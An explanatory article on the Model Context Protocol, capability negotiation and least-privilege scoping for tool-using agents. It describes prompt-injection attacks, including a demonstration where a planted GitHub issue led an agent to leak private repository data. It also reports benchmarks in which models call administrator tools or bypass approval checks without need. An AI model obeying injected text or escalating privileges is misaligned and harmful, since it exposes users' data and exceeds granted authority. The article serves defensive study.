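# Capability negotiation and least-privilege scoping for AI agents that connect to tools and servers

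## What does an agent connect to, and what is it being granted?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by repeatedly requesting a tool call and reading the result. Tools are software functions that do things like search a mailbox, query a database or comment on a bug report. Many belong to someone other than the agent's maker, so the agent's software and the tool provider's software must agree on which kinds of message each can handle. Engineers call this capability negotiation. Someone must also decide how much the agent may do with the user's files, accounts and money. Least-privilege scoping limits that authority to what the current task needs.

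Much of this now happens through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets AI applications discover and use tools, data and prompt templates offered by servers. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share of tools that take actions.

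### One request from end to end

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides the work among a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the AI application, such as Visual Studio Code or Claude Desktop. It creates a separate client for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server. The servers offer the tools and can run on the user's machine or remotely. In the newest revision, dated 28 July 2026, MCP's *Architecture* (2026) assigns most of the responsibility to the host, which controls the connections, enforces security policy, handles user consent and keeps the full conversation. A server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to see into other servers.

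The Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP servers* describes a travel planner whose host connects to one server for flights and hotels, a second for the weather and a third for the user's calendar and email. The host's client for each server sends a `tools/list` request to find out which tools the server offers. The reply gives each tool's name, a plain-English description and a schema that formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. The host then combines the lists from all the servers into a single registry for the model, as the protocol's *Architecture overview* explains.

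At this point the tool list enters the model's context, the text that the model processes to produce its next output. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's programming interface builds a special system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) from the tool definitions, the tool configuration and any system prompt the developer supplied. The model therefore reads the tool descriptions, which the server's author wrote, alongside its instructions.

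Suppose the user asks for a holiday in Barcelona. The model outputs a structured call to the tool `searchFlights`, with New York, Barcelona and a date as arguments. The call has no effect outside the model until the host acts on it. The host intercepts the call, may show it to the user for approval, and finds the client connected to the tool's server. That client sends a `tools/call` request, and the server runs the search and returns the result through the client to the host, which adds it to the conversation. The model reads the result there and may then request a hotel booking, a calendar entry and an email to the user's colleagues.

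For a remote server, the client sends an access token in the header of each HTTP request, separate from the tool's name and arguments. A local server that communicates over standard input and output should take its credentials from its environment, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Neither arrangement requires the model to see the credentials, and a model cannot leak a token that never entered its context. But keeping the token out of the context does not limit how it is used. Any call the host allows runs with the user's authority, regardless of what text led the model to request it.

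Besides tools, a server can offer resources and prompt templates. Resources are data, such as file contents or calendar entries, that the application retrieves and supplies to the model. Prompt templates (MCP calls them simply "prompts") are reusable instruction texts; the travel planner has one named "Plan a vacation", with fields for destination, duration, budget and interests. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) sorts the three by who controls them. The user invokes a prompt template, typically through a slash command or a menu. The application decides which resources to attach. The model controls tools, and can discover and invoke them without anyone having selected them for the task.

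That makes tools the main concern for permissions. Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it prescribes no interface for this, and a host may let users approve some operations in advance. The November 2025 specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), classed tools as arbitrary code execution and warned against trusting a tool's description unless it comes from a trusted server. Resources and templates are a less direct concern, but their text also enters the model's context, where it can affect which tools the model calls.

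### Three meanings of "capability"

The word "capability" has at least three meanings in this field, and they differ on whether a capability grants any power to act.

In MCP, a capability is a feature that a client or server declares it supports. A client might declare elicitation, the ability to put a server's question to the user, and a server might declare tools and resources. The two sides used to exchange these declarations in an opening handshake, but the July 2026 revision removed it, and clients now attach their declarations to every request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The declarations keep each side from attempting an operation the other cannot handle. A server that declares tools can answer requests about tools, but the declaration does not authorise any particular action, such as opening a file or making a payment.

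Product descriptions and much security writing use "capability" for both what an agent is able to do and what it is allowed to do, such as reading a mailbox or deleting a record. "Permission" is the better term for what it is allowed to do, meaning authority to perform an action on a resource, enforced outside the model. Enforcement has to be outside the model because the model's behaviour is probabilistic. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a probabilistic gatekeeper might correctly refuse unauthorised access 99% of the time and still leave an attacker the remaining 1% to exploit. Instructing the model never to delete files may well reduce deletions, but it does not remove the agent's permission to delete them.

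The oldest of the three meanings comes from operating-systems research and goes back to work by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn in the 1960s. In this sense, a capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and carries the authority to use it. An open file handle on a Unix system is a close example. A program that receives the handle can use that file, even if it isn't allowed to open it by name, but gains no access to any other file. Researchers often write "object-capability" to distinguish this meaning from the others.

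From here on, "declared capability" means a protocol feature, "permission" means authority over a resource, and "object-capability" means a reference that carries authority. "Capability negotiation" concerns only declared capabilities.

### Access tokens and scopes

An access token is a credential that a client presents to a server to show what the client may do. MCP takes its token rules from OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets one application act on a user's account in another without learning the user's password. A separate authorization server asks the user for approval and issues the token, which the MCP server then checks. The Agentic AI Foundation compares the authorization server to a passport office, which establishes who someone is and what they were granted, and the MCP server to a bouncer, who decides whether the document is valid at this door. The client must name the server it wants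 the token for, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other, so a token for the calendar server won't work at the flight server. These are bearer tokens, so anyone who holds one can use it. Authorization is optional in MCP, and a server can comply with the protocol without requiring a token.

A scope is a text label in the token, such as `files:read`, that stands for a set of permissions. When a client sends a request without a token, the server refuses it with HTTP status code 401 and should name the required scopes. If the client later tries to change a file with a token that covers only reading, the server should refuse with code 403 and name the scope `files:write`. The client can then request a token with wider permissions, a process called step-up authorization. The server decides how much each label covers. `files:read` could mean one folder or everything the user has stored,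 and the label isn't tied to a particular task.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as one of eight design principles for secure systems. Their example was the military "need to know" rule, under which officers with a clearance may read only the documents relevant to their duties. They meant the principle to guard against accidents as much as attacks. A program with few privileges can do little damage when it goes wrong, and when someone misuses a privilege, there are fewer programs to examine.

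Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, restate the rule for agents and add that an agent given extra rights for an action should lose them as soon as the action is complete. They pair it with complete mediation, another of the 1975 principles, which requires a check on every access, not only the first. Without those checks, least privilege has little effect, because a narrow permission checked only on the first request soon stops limiting what the agent can do.

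Even narrow permissions can cause damage when a program acts for more than one party. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic example, a story he described as nearly true, from the timesharing company Tymshare. The operators had given the company's Fortran compiler permission to write files in the system directory where it was kept, so that it could record usage statistics. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler wrote its debugging output there, destroying the company's billing data. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system could not detect that the compiler was using its permission for the user's purpose instead of the company's.

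Hardy attributed the problem to the file's name coming from one party and the authority to write to it coming from another. Object-capabilities combine the two. If the system had required the user to pass a reference to the output file, the user could have supplied only a file he was entitled to write to, and the compiler would not have had to decide whose authority to apply.

In an MCP tool call, the arguments, which might name a file, a recipient or an account, come from the model's output, while the authority comes from a token that the client attaches afterwards. Hardy complained of the same split. A bearer token resembles an object-capability in that whoever holds it can use it, but it usually covers a whole class of objects, and the arguments determine which one the call acts on. Hardy's example involved only a compiler and a careless or mischievous user, but Surapani and colleagues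 count four parties that may be distinct in a tool call: the actor that chooses the action, the user who asked for the task, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request.

The usual way to turn an agent into a confused deputy is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the data it reads as an instruction. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a five-day trip to Paris. The agent queries a flight-search tool that an attacker has compromised, and a note field in the reply tells the agent to authorise a $500 payment to the attacker's account. An agent with a payment tool and no further safeguard may comply. Instructions and data reach the model as the same kind of text, which Zhang and colleagues compare to the older problem of storing program code and data in the same memory. Surapani and colleagues argue that the attack is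 best understood as a way round authorization, because the agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority. On that view, a better-trained model is only part of the remedy, since the payment also depended on a permission that a request for flights and a hotel may never have needed.

### Why agents strain the principle

Least privilege is laborious but feasible for a conventional program. Christodorescu and colleagues use Android apps as an example. An app has a fixed range of functions, its developer selects permissions from a list, and an analyst can read the code to see whether a torch app needs the address book. An agent has no such code to inspect. It has a request in everyday language and a model that may attempt any action its tools allow, so the permissions it needs are unknown until the user states the task, and they may change with the next message.

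Their example is a browser agent asked to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is a service for managing software projects). The right policy, which is easy to write by hand, lets the agent open issue 745 and write in the comment box but touch nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs write access. Clearing the model's context and working out a new policy from the new request is secure but discards everything the agent has learned so far. The alternative is to adjust the policy while the context still holds the text of the issue page. Any outsider with access to the issue may have written that text, and it could influence the adjustment.

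Even the hand-written policy may be too strict. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine that the agent, while summarizing issue 745, discovers that it depends on another issue and decides to read that one too. Many users would want this. But prompt injection works the same way, in that text on a page changes what the agent does. They distinguish the two cases by where the text came from and how far it changed the task. A rule that confines the agent to issue 745 blocks both helpful and harmful changes.

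Browsers, an older kind of software, also run unfamiliar code with every page they load, and their makers limit the risk by recording which site each script came from and confining the script accordingly. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, agents have no dependable equivalent, because the source of an instruction is hard to establish once it is in the context and the available methods of confining its influence work only some of the time. Developers and users therefore tend to grant permissions by account or by server, since tokens and tool lists come in those units. A token that allows comments on every project the user can reach is enough for issue 745, but it also gives the agent permissions its task doesn't need, which is called over-privilege.

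## What goes wrong when an agent has more access than its task needs?

An agent whose task concerns one project may be able to comment on every project, and it will often finish the job without touching the others. The extra permission does harm when the agent or an outsider uses it. An outsider can steer the agent with injected text, or steal its token and use the permission directly. The model may also overstep on its own, by choosing a more powerful tool or reading more private data than the request requires. Better model behaviour can reduce this overstepping, but it can't stop someone from using a stolen token.

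### Steering an agent into private repositories

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs connected an agent, Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, to a GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. The account held several private repositories (stored software projects) and a public one containing a simple Pac-Man game. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers filed one containing a prompt injection. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) reports that when the user asked about the game's open issues, the agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one, where anyone could read it. The leaked material included details of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

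The attack was demonstrated on repositories prepared for the purpose, so no real user lost data. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private information because the server worked on the user's account. The attack did not depend on a bug in the server or a tampered tool.

The task needed read access to the issues of one public repository, but the agent could also read every private repository and open pull requests. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the agent from reading the salary and the moving plans, even if the model had followed all of the injected text. Making that token read-only would also have blocked the pull request. The planted issue could still have distorted the agent's summary of the bug reports, a much smaller loss.

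By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, which might have stopped the attack, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The model's safety training did not stop the attack either, though a single demonstration isn't enough to estimate how often such attacks succeed.

Invariant Labs recommends limiting the agent to the repositories it needs, but considers ordinary tokens too rigid for this. It proposes a rule, enforced outside the model, that blocks a call if it names a different repository from the previous call in the same session. The company sells the product that runs this rule, and a token limited to one repository would have been enough for the task in its demonstration. The rule is more useful to someone who works on a different project each hour and doesn't want to create a token for each.

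### Using the access without the model

Someone who steals the agent's token can send requests straight to the server. Those requests bypass the model and the host, so the host can't prompt the user about them.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how a token can come to grant more access than a task needs. A server publishes every scope it supports, and the client requests them all at the start. The resulting token carries scopes such as `files:*`, `db:*` and `admin:*`, where the asterisk stands for every operation of that kind. An attacker can then take the token from a log file or a program's memory, or intercept it on the user's machine.

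Someone who steals an agent's broad token can reach data and tools unrelated to the agent's job and call the most dangerous tools without further approval. With a token for `files:read` alone, the thief could still copy files but could not alter a database. A broad token also makes recovery harder, because cancelling it interrupts every workflow that relies on it. The logs list the same broad scope for every operation, so they don't show what the user meant to allow. This part of the guidance analyzes a threat and reports no actual theft. It recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes, but it also directs clients to request every published scope when the server's first refusal names none, so a client that follows the guidance can still end up with a broad token.

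Some servers require no token at all. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-management server that was meant for internal use but left open to the internet. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 company records containing customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. Unlike the GitHub demonstration, this case involved real data. The researchers reported the flaw and obtained an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (CVE-2025-61510). Here anonymous strangers had the unnecessary access, and a simple credential check would have removed it.

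### How deployed servers hold credentials

In a typical connection, the client presents one credential to the MCP server, and the server presents another to the service behind it, such as GitHub or a company database. Surveys of MCP servers measure one or the other, so their percentages can look contradictory when they describe different credentials.

The most useful count of the credentials that servers present to other services comes from Astrix, which sells credential management. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) collected 5,205 open-source repositories from GitHub and used a language model to classify their README files, which explain how to install and use a program. About 88% of the servers required credentials. Some 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, which typically stay valid for a long time and are rarely replaced. Only 8.5% used OAuth. Among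 the servers that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts.

The survey, published in October 2025, classified documentation and did not examine code. About 30% of the repositories did not contain real MCP servers, so the percentages rest on fewer than 4,000. The search favoured repositories with many GitHub stars. The language model could not identify the type of credential for 26.4% of servers, and Skverer considers the 88% figure probably inaccurate. The survey still supports the rougher claim that documentation for about half of the better-known open-source servers instructed users to supply a long-lived secret.

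Part of the reason lies with the services behind the servers. In March 2025, MCP adopted OAuth, which lets a server obtain short-lived credentials with a limited scope. But Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) noted the following month that some services people want to connect don't support OAuth, and many tools therefore require users to hand over an API key. Some developers have published their own keys. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) gives the example of a spreadsheet server whose code contained a working key for Google's Gemini models, which anyone who read the code could use to run up charges.

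The broadest measurement of the credentials that clients present to servers is from May 2026. Zhou and colleagues used two search engines that index internet-connected machines, sent an MCP request to each candidate and confirmed 7,973 live remote servers. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication, 29.00% required a static token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. The method misses servers behind firewalls and on private networks, where many companies would put theirs. The researchers also inspected a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the share of servers that leak something valuable is probably well below 40%.

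*Exposed by Design* (2026), an August audit, reports that 380 of 414 internet-facing servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. That figure includes servers that required a static token or key, so the comparable share in the May measurement is 69.55%. The remaining difference is probably due to how each team found its servers. Static tokens sometimes gave no protection, since the auditors often found ones that were empty or easy to guess. In a wider pool of 640 servers, they counted 687 tools that were advertised as able to run operating-system commands and required no credential. A stranger who reaches such a tool may be able to do anything on the machine that the server can do.

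Servers that use OAuth can still implement it insecurely. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. The most common problems involved dynamic client registration, which lets a new client register with an authorization server without prior arrangement. If a server accepts any return address during registration, an attacker can register their own and trick a user into approving access. The server then sends the login code to the attacker. The researchers chose the 119 from 2,428 OAuth servers partly because they supported this kind of registration, so the 100% failure rate can't be generalized to the rest.

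All these percentages count credentials by type, which doesn't determine how much access a credential grants, since a static key can be narrow and an OAuth token can cover a user's whole account. The surveys show how easily an outsider might obtain or bypass a credential, but show little about how much the outsider could then do.

### Choosing the more powerful tool

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether models choose a stronger tool when a weaker one would complete the task. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each scenario offers three tools with ordinary permissions and three with broader ones, such as administrator access or the power to skip an approval step. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six tools could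 complete the task alone, so a model that picks a stronger tool did not need it.

Each ordinary tool returns a temporary error on the first call and works on the second, while the stronger tools work immediately. The model has five turns. The main measure is the over-privileged tool use rate, the share of scenarios in which the model calls a stronger tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

In one scenario, the user asked the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The model, Qwen3-4B, called an ordinary enrolment tool and received a temporary "service unreachable" error with an instruction to retry. It then called an administrative tool that forces enrolments past the usual constraints. The student was enrolled, and a user who saw only the final message would have had little reason to complain. Retrying the first tool would have worked, and the model hadn't tried two other ordinary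 tools.

Six of the eleven models overstepped in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open-weight models Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B had the highest rates, at 64.9% and 55.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Because the rates vary so widely, one model's rate is a poor predictor of another's, even for a newer model from the same company.

Tool failures accounted for much of the behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. A test in which every tool worked the first time would have missed nearly all of these cases. But because every ordinary tool failed once, the rates are probably higher than they would be with reliable services. Most models were more likely to take administrator authority or bypass a safety check than to extend an action to more users or systems. LLaMA-3.1-8B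 bypassed checks in 74.1% of the scenarios where it had the chance, but widened the scope in only 28.3%.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not necessarily make it more careful with privileges. Yang and colleagues tested this with AgentAlign, an existing method for training agents against harmful tool use. It reduced the harmfulness score of Ministral-8B-Instruct on a separate safety test from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the over-privilege rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the harmfulness score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, while the over-privilege rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Learning to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach a model to limit its privileges when the request is legitimate, such as enrolling a student.

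The researchers then added a least-privilege instruction to the system prompt, telling the model to prefer tools with the fewest necessary permissions, to avoid elevated privileges unless strictly required, and to retry or try other tools at the same level before escalating. This covers the enrolment case almost exactly. The three Qwen models they tried it on overstepped less often with the instruction, but it helped less once the ordinary tools began to fail.

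Training aimed directly at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on 1,994 example conversations that showed reasoning about privileges and stayed with ordinary tools where possible. They then used reinforcement learning, scoring the models on the tasks they attempted. A model earned 1 point for completing the task with ordinary tools alone and 0.3 for escalating after trying all of them, and lost 1 point for using a stronger tool too early, with small adjustments for length and efficiency. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Qwen3-4B ended at 39.7% and the reasoning version of that model at 18.9%. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool selection stayed within about 4% of their previous values.

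The training tasks were new, but they followed the same design as the benchmark, including ordinary tools that fail once and then work. The models may have learned partly to expect this pattern, and the results don't show how they would behave when an ordinary tool fails permanently or when a task needs a stronger one. Even under these favourable conditions, Qwen3-8B overstepped in more than a quarter of scenarios.

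### Reading more than the request needs

An agent can also exceed its task with tools that only read. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this in eight areas that involve private data, including banking, healthcare, email and smart homes. The benchmark has 720 requests and offers six tools in each area. Two annotators identified the smallest set of tools that would satisfy each request, read literally. A third of the requests are precise, a third moderately specific and a third vague, and the three versions of a request share the same minimal set.

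Three measures compare the list of tools a model called with the list its task needed, without using a language model as judge. The scope inflation ratio is the number of tools called divided by the number needed, so a ratio of 2 means the model called twice as many tools as it needed. The completion rate is the share of needed tools that the model called; it doesn't measure whether the calls succeeded or answered the user. The privacy score adds up the categories of personal data that the unneeded tools expose, such as card numbers or diagnoses.

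For example, when a user asked for "an update on my finances", the benchmark allowed only the tool for the checking-account balance. In a typical run, the agent also called four others, for transactions, savings, cards and full account details.

All seven models called more tools than necessary. The average inflation ratio ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, and the models averaged about 0.7 unneeded calls per request. DeepSeek-v3's ratio was low partly because it failed to call 20% of the tools it needed. The wording of the request had the largest effect. Precise requests produced almost no excess calls, while vague ones produced about 2.7 times the necessary number. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made no significant difference.

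Zhang, Wan and colleagues interpret this as a consequence of unequal penalties for the two kinds of error. Suppose an unneeded call carries a penalty of *a* and missing a needed tool carries a penalty of *b*. The agent minimises the expected penalty by calling any tool whose probability of being needed exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). If missing a needed tool is nine times as bad as making an unneeded call, the threshold is one in ten, and the agent will call many tools that are probably unnecessary. Vague requests push more tools over the threshold. Adding tools to the list also raises the excess, but by less each time, because each addition tends to be less relevant; in the experiment, inflation levelled off at about 24 tools. This interpretation fits the results, but the researchers haven't shown that models make such a calculation.

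Whether the extra calls are bad depends on what users want, and many people who ask about their finances would welcome the savings balance. Raters judged 340 unneeded calls as if they had made the requests themselves. They did not want 71.2%, were neutral about 17.0% and wanted 11.8%. The unwanted share fell to 63.9% for vague requests, so OverAct's strict standard overstates the problem most for these requests, which also have the largest measured excess.

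OverAct also compared five instructions in the system prompt. The table gives averages across the seven models.

| Instruction to the model | Scope inflation ratio | Completion rate | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 1.72 | 0.93 | 1.34 |
| Use only the tools on this list (the exact minimal set) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Perform only actions the user explicitly requested | 1.42 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
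| Access the minimum data necessary and follow least privilege | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| State what the user is asking for, then do only that | 1.74 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| Ask one clarifying question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Telling the models to follow least privilege cut the privacy score by about 60%, but they also missed more of the tools they needed. Asking for clarification appears to hurt completion even more, though mainly because the benchmark never answers the question and counts the request as unfinished. Having the model restate the request barely helped. Giving the models only the tools they needed worked nearly perfectly, but someone has to know that minimal set in advance. Adding unneeded tools to the list increased unneeded calls roughly in proportion.

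Where no such list exists, the model can check its own plan. In a method called SelfAudit, the model lists the tools it intends to call, identifies the words in the request that justify each one, and removes any it cannot justify. On moderate and vague requests to four of the models, this lowered the privacy score by 43% and the completion rate from 0.94 to 0.89. Most of the reduction in the privacy score came from the removal step. When the models only had to justify their calls, the score rose by 9%. The method also depends on how the request is worded. Asked for "the latest on my social media", one model treated "latest" as justification for reading the user's posts, private messages and followers, and kept four of its five planned calls.

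### Can careful instructions replace enforced permissions?

Training and prompts reduce overstepping, but they can't replace limits on access. No task in ToolPrivBench requires the stronger tools. If the agent had no permission to use them, the over-privilege rate would be zero for every model, whereas the best result from training was 18.9%. Outside a benchmark, the developer may not know which tools a task will need, and removing the wrong one stops legitimate work. Prompts have the same problem. OverAct's only near-perfect instruction listed exactly the right tools, and anyone who has that list can give it to software that refuses every other call.

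The experiments also tested instructions under easy conditions, with harmless requests and no injected instructions in the data. Neither study measured whether a model would follow a least-privilege instruction over an injected one. The GitHub demonstration doesn't show this either, because Claude 4 Opus followed an injected instruction but had not been given a least-privilege one. A token limited to one repository would have protected the private data whichever instruction the model followed. Instructions to the model also can't limit what someone does with a stolen token.

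Instructions and training still matter for permissions that an agent must keep. An agent that maintains a company's servers may need an administrator tool for a few repairs each month. A permission check that allows those repairs will usually also allow the agent to use the tool for routine changes that an ordinary tool could make. In that case, the restraint has to come from the model or from a person who approves the call.

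## How do a client and a server agree on which features to use?

A client and a server written by different people have to agree on which revision of MCP they are using and which optional features each side supports. Revisions up to 25 November 2025 use an opening handshake for this, while the 28 July 2026 revision uses declarations in each request. Both methods are in use, so a statement about how MCP negotiates features is often true of only one of them.

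### The opening handshake

Under the older rules, which the Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) sets out, the client's first message had to be an `initialize` request. Suppose the travel planner from the first section connects to its flight server. Its client sends this message in JSON, a text format for structured data:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "initialize",
 "params": {
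   "clientInfo": {"name": "TravelPlanner", "version": "3.1"},
   "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25",
   "capabilities": {"elicitation": {"form": {}}}}}
```

The server replies under the same ID with its own declarations:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1,
 "result": {
   "serverInfo": {"name": "FlightSearch", "version": "1.4"},
   "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25",
   "capabilities": {"tools": {"listChanged": true}, "prompts": {}}}}
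```

The client then sends an `initialized` notification and normal work begins. The client has declared elicitation, so the server may ask the traveller questions through a form. The server has declared tools and prompt templates, and `listChanged` means it will notify the client when its list of tools changes. Neither message includes the names of individual tools, so the client discovers `searchFlights` only when it later sends a `tools/list` request.

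To agree on a protocol revision, the client should first propose the latest one it supports. If the server supports it too, it replies with the same revision. Otherwise, it replies with another revision it supports, preferably its latest. If the client doesn't support that one, it should disconnect.

For the rest of the session, both sides had to follow the agreed protocol revision and use only the capabilities they had negotiated. A client that did not declare elicitation at the start would therefore receive no questions for the user.

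The table shows the main capabilities each side could declare and what happened to them in July 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. Deprecated features will keep working for at least twelve months, but new software should not adopt them.

| Capability | Declared by | What it covers | July 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `elicitation` | Client | Putting a server's question to the user | Kept |
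| `sampling` | Client | Running a server's prompt through a language model | Deprecated |
| `roots` | Client | Telling the server which folders to work in | Deprecated |
| `tools` | Server | Functions the model can call | Kept |
| `resources` | Server | Data the application can read | Kept |
| `prompts` | Server | Prompt templates | Kept |
| `completions` | Server | Suggesting values for arguments | Kept |
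| `logging` | Server | Sending log messages to the client | Deprecated |
| `tasks` | Both | Long-running requests | Moved to an extension |

### Declarations on every request

The July 2026 revision has no opening exchange. The travel planner's client can send a tool call as its very first message, because the call carries everything the server needs to interpret it:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
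 "params": {
   "name": "searchFlights",
   "arguments": {"from": "New York", "to": "Barcelona"},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {"elicitation": {"form": {}}}}}}
```

Every request must state the protocol version and the client's capabilities in its `_meta` field, which holds information about the message itself. If either is missing, the server must reject the request with error -32602. An empty capabilities object means the client supports no optional features for this request, and the server must not infer any from earlier messages. The client's name and version are recommended but optional. The sample call in the Model Context Protocol's release announcement includes only the client's name and version in `_meta`, so a server that follows the specification would reject it as printed.

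Over HTTP, the client also copies the protocol version, the method and the tool's name into the request's headers. A gateway between the client and the server can then route or authorize a call without reading its body. But if the headers named a harmless tool and the body named a dangerous one, the gateway could approve the harmless tool and the server would run the dangerous one. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the server must therefore compare the headers with the body and reject a mismatch with error -32020.

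A client can send a `server/discover` request to learn what a server supports before doing anything else. Every server must implement this request, but clients can skip it and handle the error if a later request fails. The reply described in the Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) lists the server's supported revisions and capabilities. It can also include plain-language instructions for how a model should use the server. A host that adds these instructions to the model's context gives the model more text written by the server's author, as it does with tool descriptions.

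Other formats publish such information as a document that a client can read in advance. *Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025), the proposal that removed the handshake, compares `server/discover` with the MCP Server Card, a separate proposal for a file at a standard web address. Anyone can fetch a Server Card without logging in, and search engines can index it, but it suits only servers reached over HTTP. `server/discover` also works for a local server that has no web address. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 for communication between agents, uses a similar document called an Agent Card, which gives an agent's address, skills, supported protocol features and the kind of login it requires. An Agent Card describes a whole agent to which another agent might delegate a job, whereas `server/discover` describes a server, and the client still has to request the list of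 tools separately.

### When the two sides don't match

If a client requests a revision that the server does not implement, the server must return error -32022 with a list of the revisions it supports. The client should then retry with a revision they both support, or tell the user if there is none. The Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* describes this as a decision about each request, so a failed attempt leaves nothing to undo. The procedure is mostly for future revisions, because the July 2026 revision is the only one so far that works this way. The MCP server from the database company pgEdge, for example, returns -32022 to a request that names any other revision.

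A missing client capability produces a different error. For example, the model might call a hotel-booking tool and the server needs the traveller to confirm the price, but the client has sent an empty capabilities object. The server must return error -32021 and name elicitation as the required capability. If the host supports elicitation but failed to declare it, the client can correct the declaration and retry. Otherwise, the host can only report that it can't complete the booking.

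If the client had declared elicitation, the server would have replied with a result marked `input_required` that contained its question. The client would have passed the question to the traveller and resent the booking call with the answer attached. Under the older revisions, the server sent such questions as its own requests, which required a connection that stayed open in both directions. Now it can send them only in reply to a client request.

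Hefner and Roth's proposal assigned error code -32004 to the version error and -32003 to the missing capability, but the Model Context Protocol maintainers renumbered both before the release. Software written against the drafts may still return the old codes.

Features outside the core protocol are extensions. The client and server each list the extensions they support in an `extensions` field among their capabilities, with an identifier and any settings for each. For example, the MCP Apps extension lets servers supply interactive interfaces, and a client that supports it lists `io.modelcontextprotocol/ui` and the type of content it can display. Companies can define extensions under their own prefixes.

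When only one side supports an extension, that side must either fall back to the core protocol or reject the request with an error. A flight server that normally displays a clickable seat map could return the available seats as text instead, or reject the request if the seat map were essential. The specification leaves this choice open and recommends that each extension document its expected fallback. Some extensions define new kinds of result, and a client must treat any kind it does not recognise as invalid, so a server can't safely use an extension without knowing that the client supports it.

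### Why MCP dropped the handshake and the session

Hefner and Roth objected to the handshake mainly because it made servers harder to run at scale. A busy service runs many copies of its server behind a load balancer, which passes each request to whichever copy is free. Only the copy that had taken part in the handshake knew the agreed revision and capabilities, so operators had to route each client back to the same copy, which spread the load unevenly. If that copy crashed, the client had to reconnect and repeat the handshake. Developers also had to write code to create and delete the stored information for each client, which Hefner and Roth describe as a common source of bugs and memory leaks.

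Making the handshake optional was considered and rejected because every client and server would then have needed two sets of code. Without a handshake, a server must authenticate and authorize each request independently, which is the complete mediation that Saltzer and Schroeder called for in 1975. A server that had checked the user's identity only during `initialize` would otherwise no longer check it at all.

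Even without the handshake, a server could still give a client a session ID and store information under it, such as the contents of a shopping basket. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) argued that this had never worked reliably, because MCP did not define when a session began or ended. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, and Claude.ai did so until recently. Typically, desktop applications kept one session from launch until the user quit, and web applications started a new one on each page load. A server that tied an open browser window to the session might lose the window before the next call, or share it among several unrelated conversations.

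Each session also allowed only one of each resource. Alexander gives the example of an agent that sends out several subagents to research purchases. The subagents should fill the same basket, but each needs its own browser. If they share a session, they interfere with one another's browsing, but with separate sessions they can't share the basket.

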